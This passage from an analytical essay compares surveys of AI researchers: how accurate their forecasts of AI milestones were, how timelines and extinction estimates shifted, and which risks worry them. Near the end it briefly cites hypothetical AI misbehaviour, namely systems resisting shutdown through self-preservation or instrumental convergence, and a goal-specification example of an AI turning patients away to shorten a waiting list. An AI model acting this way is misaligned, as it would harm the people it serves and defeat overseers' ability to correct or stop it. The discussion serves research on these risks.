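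OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published on 6 October 2026, comes closer. It presents 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. The full conjecture is one of the Millennium Prize problems, which ESPAI gives as examples of long-standing unsolved problems.

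It is too soon to say that either task is done. No journal has had time to referee the manuscripts, and OpenAI says that those without formal proofs may contain errors. A Lean proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that a top journal would publish it. The survey also requires the machine to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with them itself, so it matters how much people helped to choose the problems and select the results. Proving a special case may not count as solving the unsolved problem.

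If the work holds up, machines will have reached the theorem milestone about two decades before 2045, the year by which the 2023 respondents gave it a 50% chance. This would not strictly refute the forecast, which allowed some chance of success by 2026. The median respondent in 2016 gave a 10% chance by 2026, despite expecting the chance to reach 50% only in 2066. The respondents' mistake about the order of the milestones would be harder to explain away, because the theorems would have arrived before the dates most of them gave for the novel.

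### Do other forecasters do better?

AI researchers might forecast badly and still be more accurate than other groups. Testing this requires asking several groups the same questions on the same day and later comparing their answers with what happened. LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, is designed to do this. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Respondents to the 2022 ESPAI also underestimated progress, but not all of LEAP's experts are AI researchers, and the institute's assessment is provisional because the forecasts are still running.

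Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has scored in more detail a survey that the AI Digest ran for 2025. The scored forecasts looked about a year ahead. The survey's 421 forecasters were mostly readers of the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, not a sample of researchers. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave it more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes.

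| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
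| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts are impressive, especially for FrontierMath, where the score rose twentyfold. The group expected too much only on SWE-bench Verified, and flaws in that benchmark may be part of the reason. In *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, The Decoder reports on an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

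The forecasters did much worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Revenue was almost twice what they expected, and public concern barely rose. OpenAI had rated the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as medium, and the forecasters gave only a 30% chance that it would raise the rating to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that benchmarks are easier to forecast because there are more good data to extrapolate from. It found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later, so a year of good benchmark forecasts gives little reason to prefer either group's date.

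This group's success does not show that it would forecast better than ESPAI's researchers. It forecast scores on existing tests one year ahead and could see the current scores. ESPAI's respondents had a few minutes to make forecasts about tasks that might be decades away, and most of those tasks have no agreed test.

Metaculus, a website that scores people's forecasts, has a longer record. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions there, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often something has happened before, but by less on AI (0.88 points) than on all questions (1.25 points). Alexander describes the advantage on AI as about half as large, but it is about 70% as large. AI may be harder to predict, or the site's questions about it may be harder.

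Metaculus forecasts have been less stable on long-range questions. The forecast date for general AI, under a fairly undemanding definition, was initially 2055, fell to 2033 after GPT-3's release in 2020, rose by about 15 years, then dropped sharply in spring 2022. If the later estimates were right, the earlier ones were wrong by decades. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, but that stability is useful only if the date is roughly correct.

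### HLMI dates and extinction probabilities

None of these results directly tests the forecasts that people quote most. HLMI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say how far off the forecast of 2047 was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The 2016 respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. That date has passed without HLMI, as a 10% forecast would lead us to expect. This is evidence against a forecast of even odds by 2025, but it barely helps to show whether 10% was a better forecast than 1%.

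The errors on narrower tasks don't show that HLMI will come well before 2047. Researchers in 2022 underestimated progress on language, and researchers in 2023 may have greatly underestimated progress on mathematics, but HLMI covers every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. If machines could prove theorems twenty years earlier than forecast, HLMI would be no closer as long as robots still couldn't wire a house. The few results from 2016 on physical work suggest that researchers expected progress there too soon. AI that does research could speed up robotics too, but the scores on these 32 tasks are not evidence for or against this.

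Alexander warns against correcting in only one direction. People who expect AI soon remember the milestones that came early, while people who expect it late remember the hype, and both can find examples in the same table. The record instead supports a wider range of dates than the headline date suggests. If researchers can be off by five or ten years on tasks that were months away, there is no good reason to treat 2047 as different from 2037 or 2057. The large effects of question wording support the same conclusion, and Grace and colleagues themselves cite them as a sign that the answers are not an accurate guide.

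Forecasts of extinction lack even this indirect evidence. If a 5% risk is spread evenly over a hundred years, the chance of surviving the first three is 99.85%, so humanity's survival since the 2023 survey is very weak evidence against a 5% estimate.

A good record of forecasting what AI can do would be weak evidence that researchers can forecast its effects on people. The size of the risk depends on what governments, companies and criminals do with capable systems, and on whether engineers learn to control them. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted a mathematics score almost exactly but misjudged how much money AI companies would make in the same year. For the same reason, a poor record on novels and video games is equally weak evidence that the 5% estimate is too high or too low.

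## How have the answers changed from survey to survey?

Readers can compare the HLMI dates with those that earlier respondents gave, although it is too early to check the dates against events. ESPAI suits this comparison because AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions the same since 2016. The 2024 figures below come from Portfolio. Most of the others come from Grace and colleagues and from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey.

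| Survey | 50% date for HLMI | Years away | 50% date for FAOL | Years away | Median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome | Median chance of extinction or disempowerment (general version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 | 5% | Not asked |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 142 | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | – | 10% |

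(Portfolio does not give the 2024 median for extremely bad outcomes.)

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, while Grace and colleagues give 2060 in their journal paper. The earlier date comes from *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), a preliminary report published the day after the survey closed. It gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 37 years, which is 2059 when counted from 2022. The journal paper also gives 37 years, so the discrepancy is probably due to rounding. Respondents answered in mid-2022, and 37.3 years from then, for example, would be late 2059, which rounds to 2060. The journal paper's date is the better one to cite, though the difference is too small to matter.

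An easier mistake is to confuse the forecast date with the wait until that date. In the same preliminary report, Grace wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016. She meant that the wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six years had passed, so the forecast date had moved only two years earlier. Portfolio likewise reports that the wait shrank from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Of that 27-year drop, eight years come from the passage of time and 19 from a change in the forecast.

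The last two columns show answers to different questions, so the 5% from 2016 and the 10% from 2024 are not evidence that researchers' fears doubled.

### The thirteen-year fall

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. Researchers may have learned something in those fifteen months, but the date could also have moved because different kinds of people replied, because the public mood had changed, or by chance.

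Chance is the easiest explanation to test. Grace and colleagues compared the answers of respondents who had the fixed-probabilities framing using Yuen's test, which drops the highest and lowest answers from each group before comparing averages, so that a few enormous answers cannot decide the result. If opinion had not changed, a difference as large as the one they found for HLMI would turn up about once in 10,000 pairs of samples (*p* = .0001), and for FAOL about once in 190 (*p* = .0052). Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for either fall, but the test cannot distinguish a change in opinion from a change in the sample.

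The most obvious change to the sample, the expansion from two venues to six, cannot explain the fall. In 2023, respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML gave almost the same HLMI date as those who had published only at the new venues. A change in where respondents come from would not be enough either. People with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest in 2023, and when two groups' curves are averaged, the combined 50% date always lies between the two separate dates. Even a change from a sample with no such people to one made up entirely of them would therefore have moved the date by only 11 years. Some other difference between the 2022 and 2023 respondents may have mattered, but it would have to be large.

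On the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both surveys, the average date moved only one year earlier. Respondents brought 21 tasks forward and pushed 11 back. This small shift is easier to reconcile with the thirteen-year fall for HLMI if both are measured as waits. The surveys were about a year apart, so a date that moved one year earlier meant a wait two years shorter. That is a third off a wait of six years or a quarter off a wait of eight, and most of these tasks were about that close. The wait for HLMI fell by 35%, from 37 years to 24. The wait for FAOL also fell by 35%, from 142 years to 93, though its date moved by 48 years. Since different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions, the match suggests that researchers in general had shortened the waits they expected by about a third.

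The FAOL date had moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, so part of its fall since then may only have reversed that change. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across the 2016 and 2023 surveys, 15 had later dates in 2023 and three had earlier ones. Respondents in 2023 also gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, but an earlier one for AI researchers. Yet the typical respondent in 2023 expected HLMI 14 years sooner than the typical respondent in 2016 had.

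The effects of mood and evidence are the hardest to separate because both changed between the two surveys. ChatGPT came out, two open letters on AI safety received wide publicity, and governments began to discuss regulation. A researcher who brought her forecast forward in 2023 may have been reacting to what language models could do, to a year of headlines about them, or to both.

One survey question might have helped, because it asks about researchers' own experience. In 2016, 67% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, compared with 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. These figures give no sign that researchers suddenly found their own areas speeding up after ChatGPT. But someone who has worked in an area for ten years is comparing two five-year periods, so a single remarkable year might not change their answer.

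The 2024 survey provides better evidence that the fall was not just a passing effect of the excitement of 2023. By December 2024 the HLMI date had moved five years earlier and the FAOL date 18 years earlier, whereas one would expect a fall caused by excitement to reverse as the excitement wore off. Most likely, researchers saw language models improve faster than they had expected and revised their forecasts, though the surveys cannot prove this.

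### Did researchers become twice as worried?

Between 2023 and 2024, the median answer to the general extinction-or-disempowerment question doubled, but the underlying answers changed much less. In 2023, between 46% and 47% of respondents across the three versions gave a probability of at least 10%, weighting each version by its number of answers. In 2024, Portfolio reported 51% for the three versions together. Because the share had passed one half, the median jumped to the next round number.

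With 2,637 answers in one year and 1,489 in the other, a rise of about 4.5 percentage points is nearly three times its standard error, so it is probably more than sampling noise. However, the response rate also fell, from 15% to 10%. If opinions had stayed the same, and people who put the risk at 10% or more had been as likely as others to reply in 2023, they would have had to be only about 1.2 times as likely as others to reply in 2024 to produce the whole rise. Researchers' estimates probably went up a little. "Doubled" describes the median but would give most readers the wrong idea of how many people had changed their answers.

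The headline figure, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome, stayed at 5% between 2016 and 2023, but other answers to the same question became less optimistic. The median for an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10%, and the median for an outcome that is bad on balance rose from 10% to 15%.

### Who changed their mind?

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each survey draws a new sample from a similar population. It can show that the average answer has changed but not which people caused the change. Suppose that 40% of respondents in one survey expect HLMI by 2050 and 50% do in the next. A tenth of the field may have switched to expecting HLMI by 2050, or 30% may have done so while 20% switched the other way. The total could also rise by ten points without anyone changing their mind, if a quarter of the field left and newcomers replaced them, and 30% of the leavers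 but 70% of the newcomers expected HLMI by 2050. Such turnover is possible in ESPAI because each survey invites people who published in the previous year. A student with a first paper joins the population, and someone who published nothing that year drops out.

Tracking individual changes of mind requires surveying the same people again. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey. As they report in *Forecasting AI Progress*, 84 replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. For these people, the team kept the 2016 definition of HLMI. The date by which they collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076, or from 46 years after the first survey to 57 years after the second.

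The change was not statistically significant. With only 49 people who disagree widely, even a 14-year shift can be due to chance. The result does not show that researchers had become more cautious, but it also does not support the idea that they were already predicting earlier dates in the late 2010s.

The team also surveyed a new sample in 2019, and 289 of its members gave a combined date of 2060. That is two years later than the 2016 date when both are calculated in the same way. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, as ESPAI does, then drew one combined curve from the median *k* and the median *θ*. When they applied this method to the 2016 answers, they got 2058. The published 2016 date of 2061 came from a different way of combining the curves.

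The wording had also changed. The new sample was asked when machines would collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is easier than the 2016 milestone of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so a group with the same opinions as in 2016 should have given an earlier date. There may therefore have been a shift towards later forecasts despite the near-identical dates, which would agree with the panel. On narrower tasks, the 2019 respondents often gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents. They gave AI even odds of writing a *New York Times* best-seller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the earlier survey.

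### A standing panel

LEAP is a much larger attempt to follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Its roughly 340 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their forecasts in writing, so the institute can see who revised an answer and what reasons they gave.

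The design has drawbacks. Each monthly round mostly contains new questions, so the institute can measure a change of mind only when it repeats an old one. Some panellists will drop out, and those who stay may become less typical of their colleagues, because few AI researchers spend three years making monthly forecasts. LEAP also has far fewer AI researchers than ESPAI, so although it can follow individuals better, it measures the field as a whole less precisely.

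The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers from spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming the panellists reach that agreement before 2100, the median year forecast for it was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

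These dates look very close to ESPAI's, but they don't show whether LEAP's experts expect faster or slower progress than ESPAI's respondents, because the two surveys asked different questions. LEAP's dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. Someone who thinks AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, gives it a 0.8 × 50% = 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Her 50% date without the condition is therefore later than 2050. ESPAI's date has no such condition, and HLMI includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out.

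Another question in the same round will be easier to check. The research organisation METR measures the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take a human expert. At a success rate of 80%, the record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026.

| Median forecast, LEAP 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
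| Longest task at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI reaches 8 hours at 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. At that rate AI would reach eight hours in the autumn of 2027, but the median expert gave 2030. The experts may have expected progress to slow, or they may not have checked whether their two answers were consistent. The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown.

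On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart. Panellists who answered in April therefore had different information about the record they were forecasting from those who answered after the update. When the institute repeats the question, some forecasts may change only because the panellists first answered before the update.

### Stability and accuracy

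The close agreement between the 2016 and 2022 HLMI dates is no evidence that either was accurate. If the 2023 date is closer to the truth, both earlier dates were wrong by a similar amount; otherwise, the change in 2023 was a mistake.

Some answers have stayed steady even as researchers' forecasts for the arrival of HLMI moved earlier. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. Getting the same answers from three similar samples suggests that the question is reliable, but nobody can check whether the answers are right before HLMI exists.

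Changing a forecast isn't a sign of incompetence either. Someone who had expected a system like ChatGPT to take another decade would be ignoring evidence if she kept her date the same after its release. But a good forecaster should avoid moving her date in a direction she could have foreseen. If she expects next year's results to make her bring it forward, she already has a reason to do so today. The HLMI dates moved earlier in two surveys in a row, 2023 and 2024. Two moves prove little, especially since different people answered each time, but several more in the same direction would suggest that researchers keep underestimating the pace of AI and don't correct for it enough.

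### Old answers in new publications

Forecasts that change this quickly also go out of date quickly. How soon the public sees them has varied a great deal.

| Survey | When people answered | When results came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | May to June 2016 | May 2017 | 11 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | September 2019 to March 2020 | June 2022 | Over 2 years |
| ESPAI 2022 | June to August 2022 | August 2022 (preliminary) | 1 day |
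| ESPAI 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 (preprint) | 10 weeks |
| ESPAI 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 | 21 months |

Peer review alone does not explain the longest delays. Grace and colleagues released a preprint of the 2023 results within ten weeks of closing the survey, although the journal version did not appear until October 2025.

While the 2024 answers remained unpublished, others kept citing the 2023 ones. In March 2026, Kestin and Soares compared their Harvard audience with the 2023 median of 5%, and noted that AI had advanced considerably since then. A month later, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as researchers' date for HLMI. Both used the latest published ESPAI figures, but AI Impacts had for more than a year held newer answers, with a median of 10% and a date of 2042.

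Even those answers described opinion at the end of 2024, before AI's rapid gains in mathematics. Nobody knows how the same researchers would have answered in September 2026, but the HLMI date had moved thirteen years in the fifteen months around ChatGPT's release, and more time than that had passed since the 2024 survey. It would be careless to write in autumn 2026 that AI researchers "expect" HLMI by 2042 without giving the survey's date.

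Portfolio does tell readers that the answers were more than 18 months old, and adds that this does not make them less important. That is fair for the article's main argument, that researchers were worried well before the alarming news of recent weeks, because showing this requires old answers. They are much weaker evidence of when researchers now expect HLMI. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania also gives the date of the survey. He reports that a quarter of respondents put the risk of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. But he writes in the present tense, and the answers cannot show whether researchers still disagreed as widely in September 2026.

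Faster polls exist, such as one that the news site Cybernews ran among 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. In it, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. With so few respondents, the first figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points even if the sample was random. The poll's definition of general intelligence also requires only a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier to achieve than HLMI. The poll is therefore no substitute for a new round of ESPAI. AI Impacts could avoid most of the delay by publishing the main figures at once and the full analysis later, as it did in 2022.

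## What do the surveys show about researchers' values and concerns?

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ESPAI's forecast date for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, but the share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority barely changed. Grace and colleagues reported 68% of 263 respondents in 2022 and 70% of 1,329 in 2023, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 2016 the share was only 49% of 167 respondents, and the 19-point rise between then and 2022 is about four times its standard error.

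### More safety research, at no stated cost

AI Impacts defined AI safety research as work whose main aim is to minimise the risks of AI systems rather than to improve their capabilities. It asked how much society should prioritise such research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". If safety research received more attention in 2023 than in 2016, someone whose ideal amount had stayed the same would have had less reason to answer "more" in 2023. The rise from 49% to 70% may therefore understate how much opinion shifted, although many respondents probably had only a vague idea of how much safety research there was in either year.

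The question also leaves out what society would give up for more safety research, which could mean higher taxes, less computing power for other AI projects or delays to new products. A researcher who would accept only higher taxes gives the same answer as one who would accept all three.

In 2023, AI Impacts had some respondents read a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". (A system told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might do it by turning patients away.) Of these respondents, 54% called the problem Russell describes very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

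These answers are consistent with each other. If a problem is very hard, a year of work on it may achieve little, and some respondents may think it will be easier to study once more advanced systems exist. Russell's problem is also only one part of safety research, so the answers don't show that the 70% would shrink if the question mentioned what would have to be given up. Still, many researchers evidently call a problem important without wanting their colleagues to drop other work for it. Compared with 2016, respondents rated the problem as more important, harder and more valuable to work on.

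In 2023 AI Impacts also asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred pace of AI progress, ESPAI 2023 | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Overall, 35% of respondents preferred progress slower than the current speed and 39% preferred it faster. They had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so they didn't need to worry about a rival catching up. Their answers therefore don't show whether they would support a slowdown by one company or one country. "Current speed" meant the speed in October 2023, and someone who was happy with that might find the speed in 2026 too fast.

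Wanting more safety research is clearly different from wanting to slow down. If 70% of researchers want more of it and only 35% prefer slower progress, at least half of those who want more safety research do not prefer slower progress. At least 9% must want both more safety research and faster progress, because 70% and 39% add up to 109%. (This assumes that the people who answered each question were fair samples of the same population.)

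### What worries them most

AI Impacts showed 1,345 respondents eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. These are the shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the top five:

| Scenario, ESPAI 2023 | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
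| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 73% |
| AI worsens inequality by benefiting certain people disproportionately | 71% |

Grace and colleagues found that 47% of respondents had "substantial" or "extreme" concern about near-full automation leaving most people economically powerless. They also ranked the scenarios by how extreme the concern was, and a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals are "not set right" came seventh. Even the scenario that worried respondents least was a substantial or extreme concern for more than 30% of them.

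The "concern" ratings are hard to interpret. As Grace and colleagues point out, a respondent may choose "extreme" because a scenario would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both. Deepfakes already exist, so respondents need only judge how harmful they are. With engineered viruses, one respondent may think an attack unlikely but capable of killing millions, while another expects several attacks that doctors can contain. Both might choose "substantial", but they would want different precautions. Others may read "deserves concern" as a question about neglect and give a low rating to a danger they think already gets enough attention.

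*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study from University College London (UCL), analysed 4,260 questionnaires from June and July 2024. The team invited people who had posted preprints (papers not yet peer-reviewed) in four AI-related subjects, so the sample included scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The 4,260 are about 4% of those invited. The paper's response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire. One question let researchers name their own worries: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, with up to three categories for each answer.

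| Category | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Poor public understanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3.4% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative dangers receive. Karanam, a member of the team, went further in an article about the results titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

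Respondents could name only their main worry, so the results don't show how many were also concerned about other dangers, such as existential risk. With 51 categories, even the most common worry came up in only about a tenth of answers, and existential risk ranked 16th.

The total also depends on how the UCL team divided answers into categories. ESPAI asks about extinction and disempowerment together, but the UCL team counted "existential risk" and "disempowerment" separately, and also had categories for "alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "safety". These five add up to 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one of them. Even combined, these fears would not rank first, because nearly 25% of answers were about malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The survey is good evidence that few researchers name existential risk first, but it doesn't measure how many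 are concerned about it.

O'Donovan and colleagues criticise ESPAI for treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and for asking them to put a probability on extinction. They say this hides uncertainty and excludes other ideas of risk. But ESPAI's eleven scenarios do include some other ideas of risk, and the results look much like UCL's. In both surveys, misinformation is at or near the top and AI with the wrong goals is further down. ESPAI is the better source for how many researchers consider extinction a real possibility, and the UCL survey is better for which concerns they raise unprompted.

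Both sets of answers are now old. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the UCL team ran its survey before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

The UCL team took some of its questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, so it could compare the two groups:

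| | AI researchers, 2024 | UK public, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of AI outweigh or equal its risks | 87% | 57% |
| Risks outweigh benefits | 9% | 28% |
| AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives | Under 1% | 36% |

Researchers and the public disagree much less about harms. Both groups chose from a list, and the top three for each were disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact. The comparison is rough because the researchers worked in 92 countries, but the team checked its British respondents separately and found no substantial differences.

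### Optimists who allow for disaster

In ESPAI 2023, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

About 33% of all respondents (48% of the 68% who were optimists) were optimistic on balance but saw at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. They made up more than half of the 58% of respondents who saw such a chance, so the field does not divide neatly into people who expect AI to go well and people who fear a catastrophe.

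The format may have encouraged some of this hedging. Respondents who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may feel that each should get something, and 64% gave more than zero to both extremes. But surveys with other formats have found a similar mixture. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of the NLP Community Metasurvey, in which researchers agreed or disagreed with one statement at a time. Most respondents (87%) thought that research on natural language processing (NLP) would have a positive impact on the world. But 36% thought it plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, and 23% agreed with both statements.

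"Plausible" is as vague as "concern". One person may use it for a 1% chance and another only for chances above 30%. Some respondents also said that the comparison to nuclear war was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder statement.

Bao and two colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and sorted them by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, who summarise the study, 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public.

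### Who should answer for the consequences?

Two-thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects on the world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers have often found it easy to blame users. But "the people who create AI systems" could mean the respondent, her employer or the head of another company, and respondents may agree more easily if they are thinking of somebody else. The free-text answers also suggest that many researchers still see the danger mainly in what users do with AI.

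In the NLP Community Metasurvey, Michael and colleagues report that 59% of respondents (74% of women and 53% of men) agreed with a more pointed statement, that it is unethical to build and release a system which people can easily use in harmful ways. Only 41% thought that governments should regulate NLP systems. The team meant this as a weak statement, in favour of any regulation at all, but respondents asked which uses it covered and whether general privacy laws counted. Some who disagreed may therefore have opposed only special rules for NLP.

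Researchers were fairly strict about training data. Only a quarter of the UCL respondents would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission, as did 43% of industry researchers. Only 37% of the British public agreed, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of the researchers. Without the "don't know" answers, the public's share rises to 49%, about the same as for academics.

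Researchers are less concerned than the public about getting explanations for an AI system's decisions. In ESPAI 2023, 61% of respondents also thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to learn a typical system's true reasons for a choice.

Many researchers are unhappy with how much power companies have over their field. A majority of the UCL respondents said the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. In the NLP survey, 74% said private firms have too much influence (82% in academia and 58% in industry). Academics make up most of both samples, so a survey with more company researchers would probably find less discontent.

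*Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first report on the UCL survey, finds that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, the belief that people distrust a technology because they don't understand it. In ESPAI 2023, 55% of the 671 people who answered a question on this said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". That seems harsh, given that researchers and the British public chose the same three top harms. But the question doesn't specify whose concerns it means, and some respondents may have been thinking of fears about robots like those in films.

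### Tools or agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined why experts disagree about the risk of AI catastrophe. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes one.) The survey went to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them contacts from a safety fellowship. Every average Field reports for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so that group probably had only seven people.

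Of the respondents, 77% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least 20% must have agreed with both, so agreeing with the first statement doesn't necessarily mean supporting the people who give warnings. Those who agreed with both may think researchers should consider catastrophes, as engineers consider earthquakes, without believing that one is likely.

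Field found that beliefs clustered around two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that may escape control. People who thought that future AIs will have no goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who saw AI as a tool also tended to want AGI sooner. People who thought that advanced systems will develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should be concerned.

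These clusters are real patterns, but they are less distinct than the term "two worldviews" suggests. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. Michael and colleagues looked for similar groupings in a larger sample with more questions. The most important grouping, enthusiasm for building ever larger models, explained 11.7% of the variation in answers, and they concluded that individuals did not fall cleanly into camps.

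In the UCL survey, O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51% of researchers considered AGI inevitable. These researchers were more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%), so these results do not fit two camps either.

Field suggests that sceptics are often simply unfamiliar with the arguments. For example, 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that very different goals would lead an AI to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. (The abstract wrongly says that only 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed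 that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

Some of that gap comes from the seven safety researchers, whose average answer on turning AIs off was so low that none of them can have agreed. If all seven knew about scalable oversight, excluding them raises the share who agreed among people who knew about it from 15% to a little over 20%. Other links are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, although Field concludes that the connection between familiarity and concern is strong.

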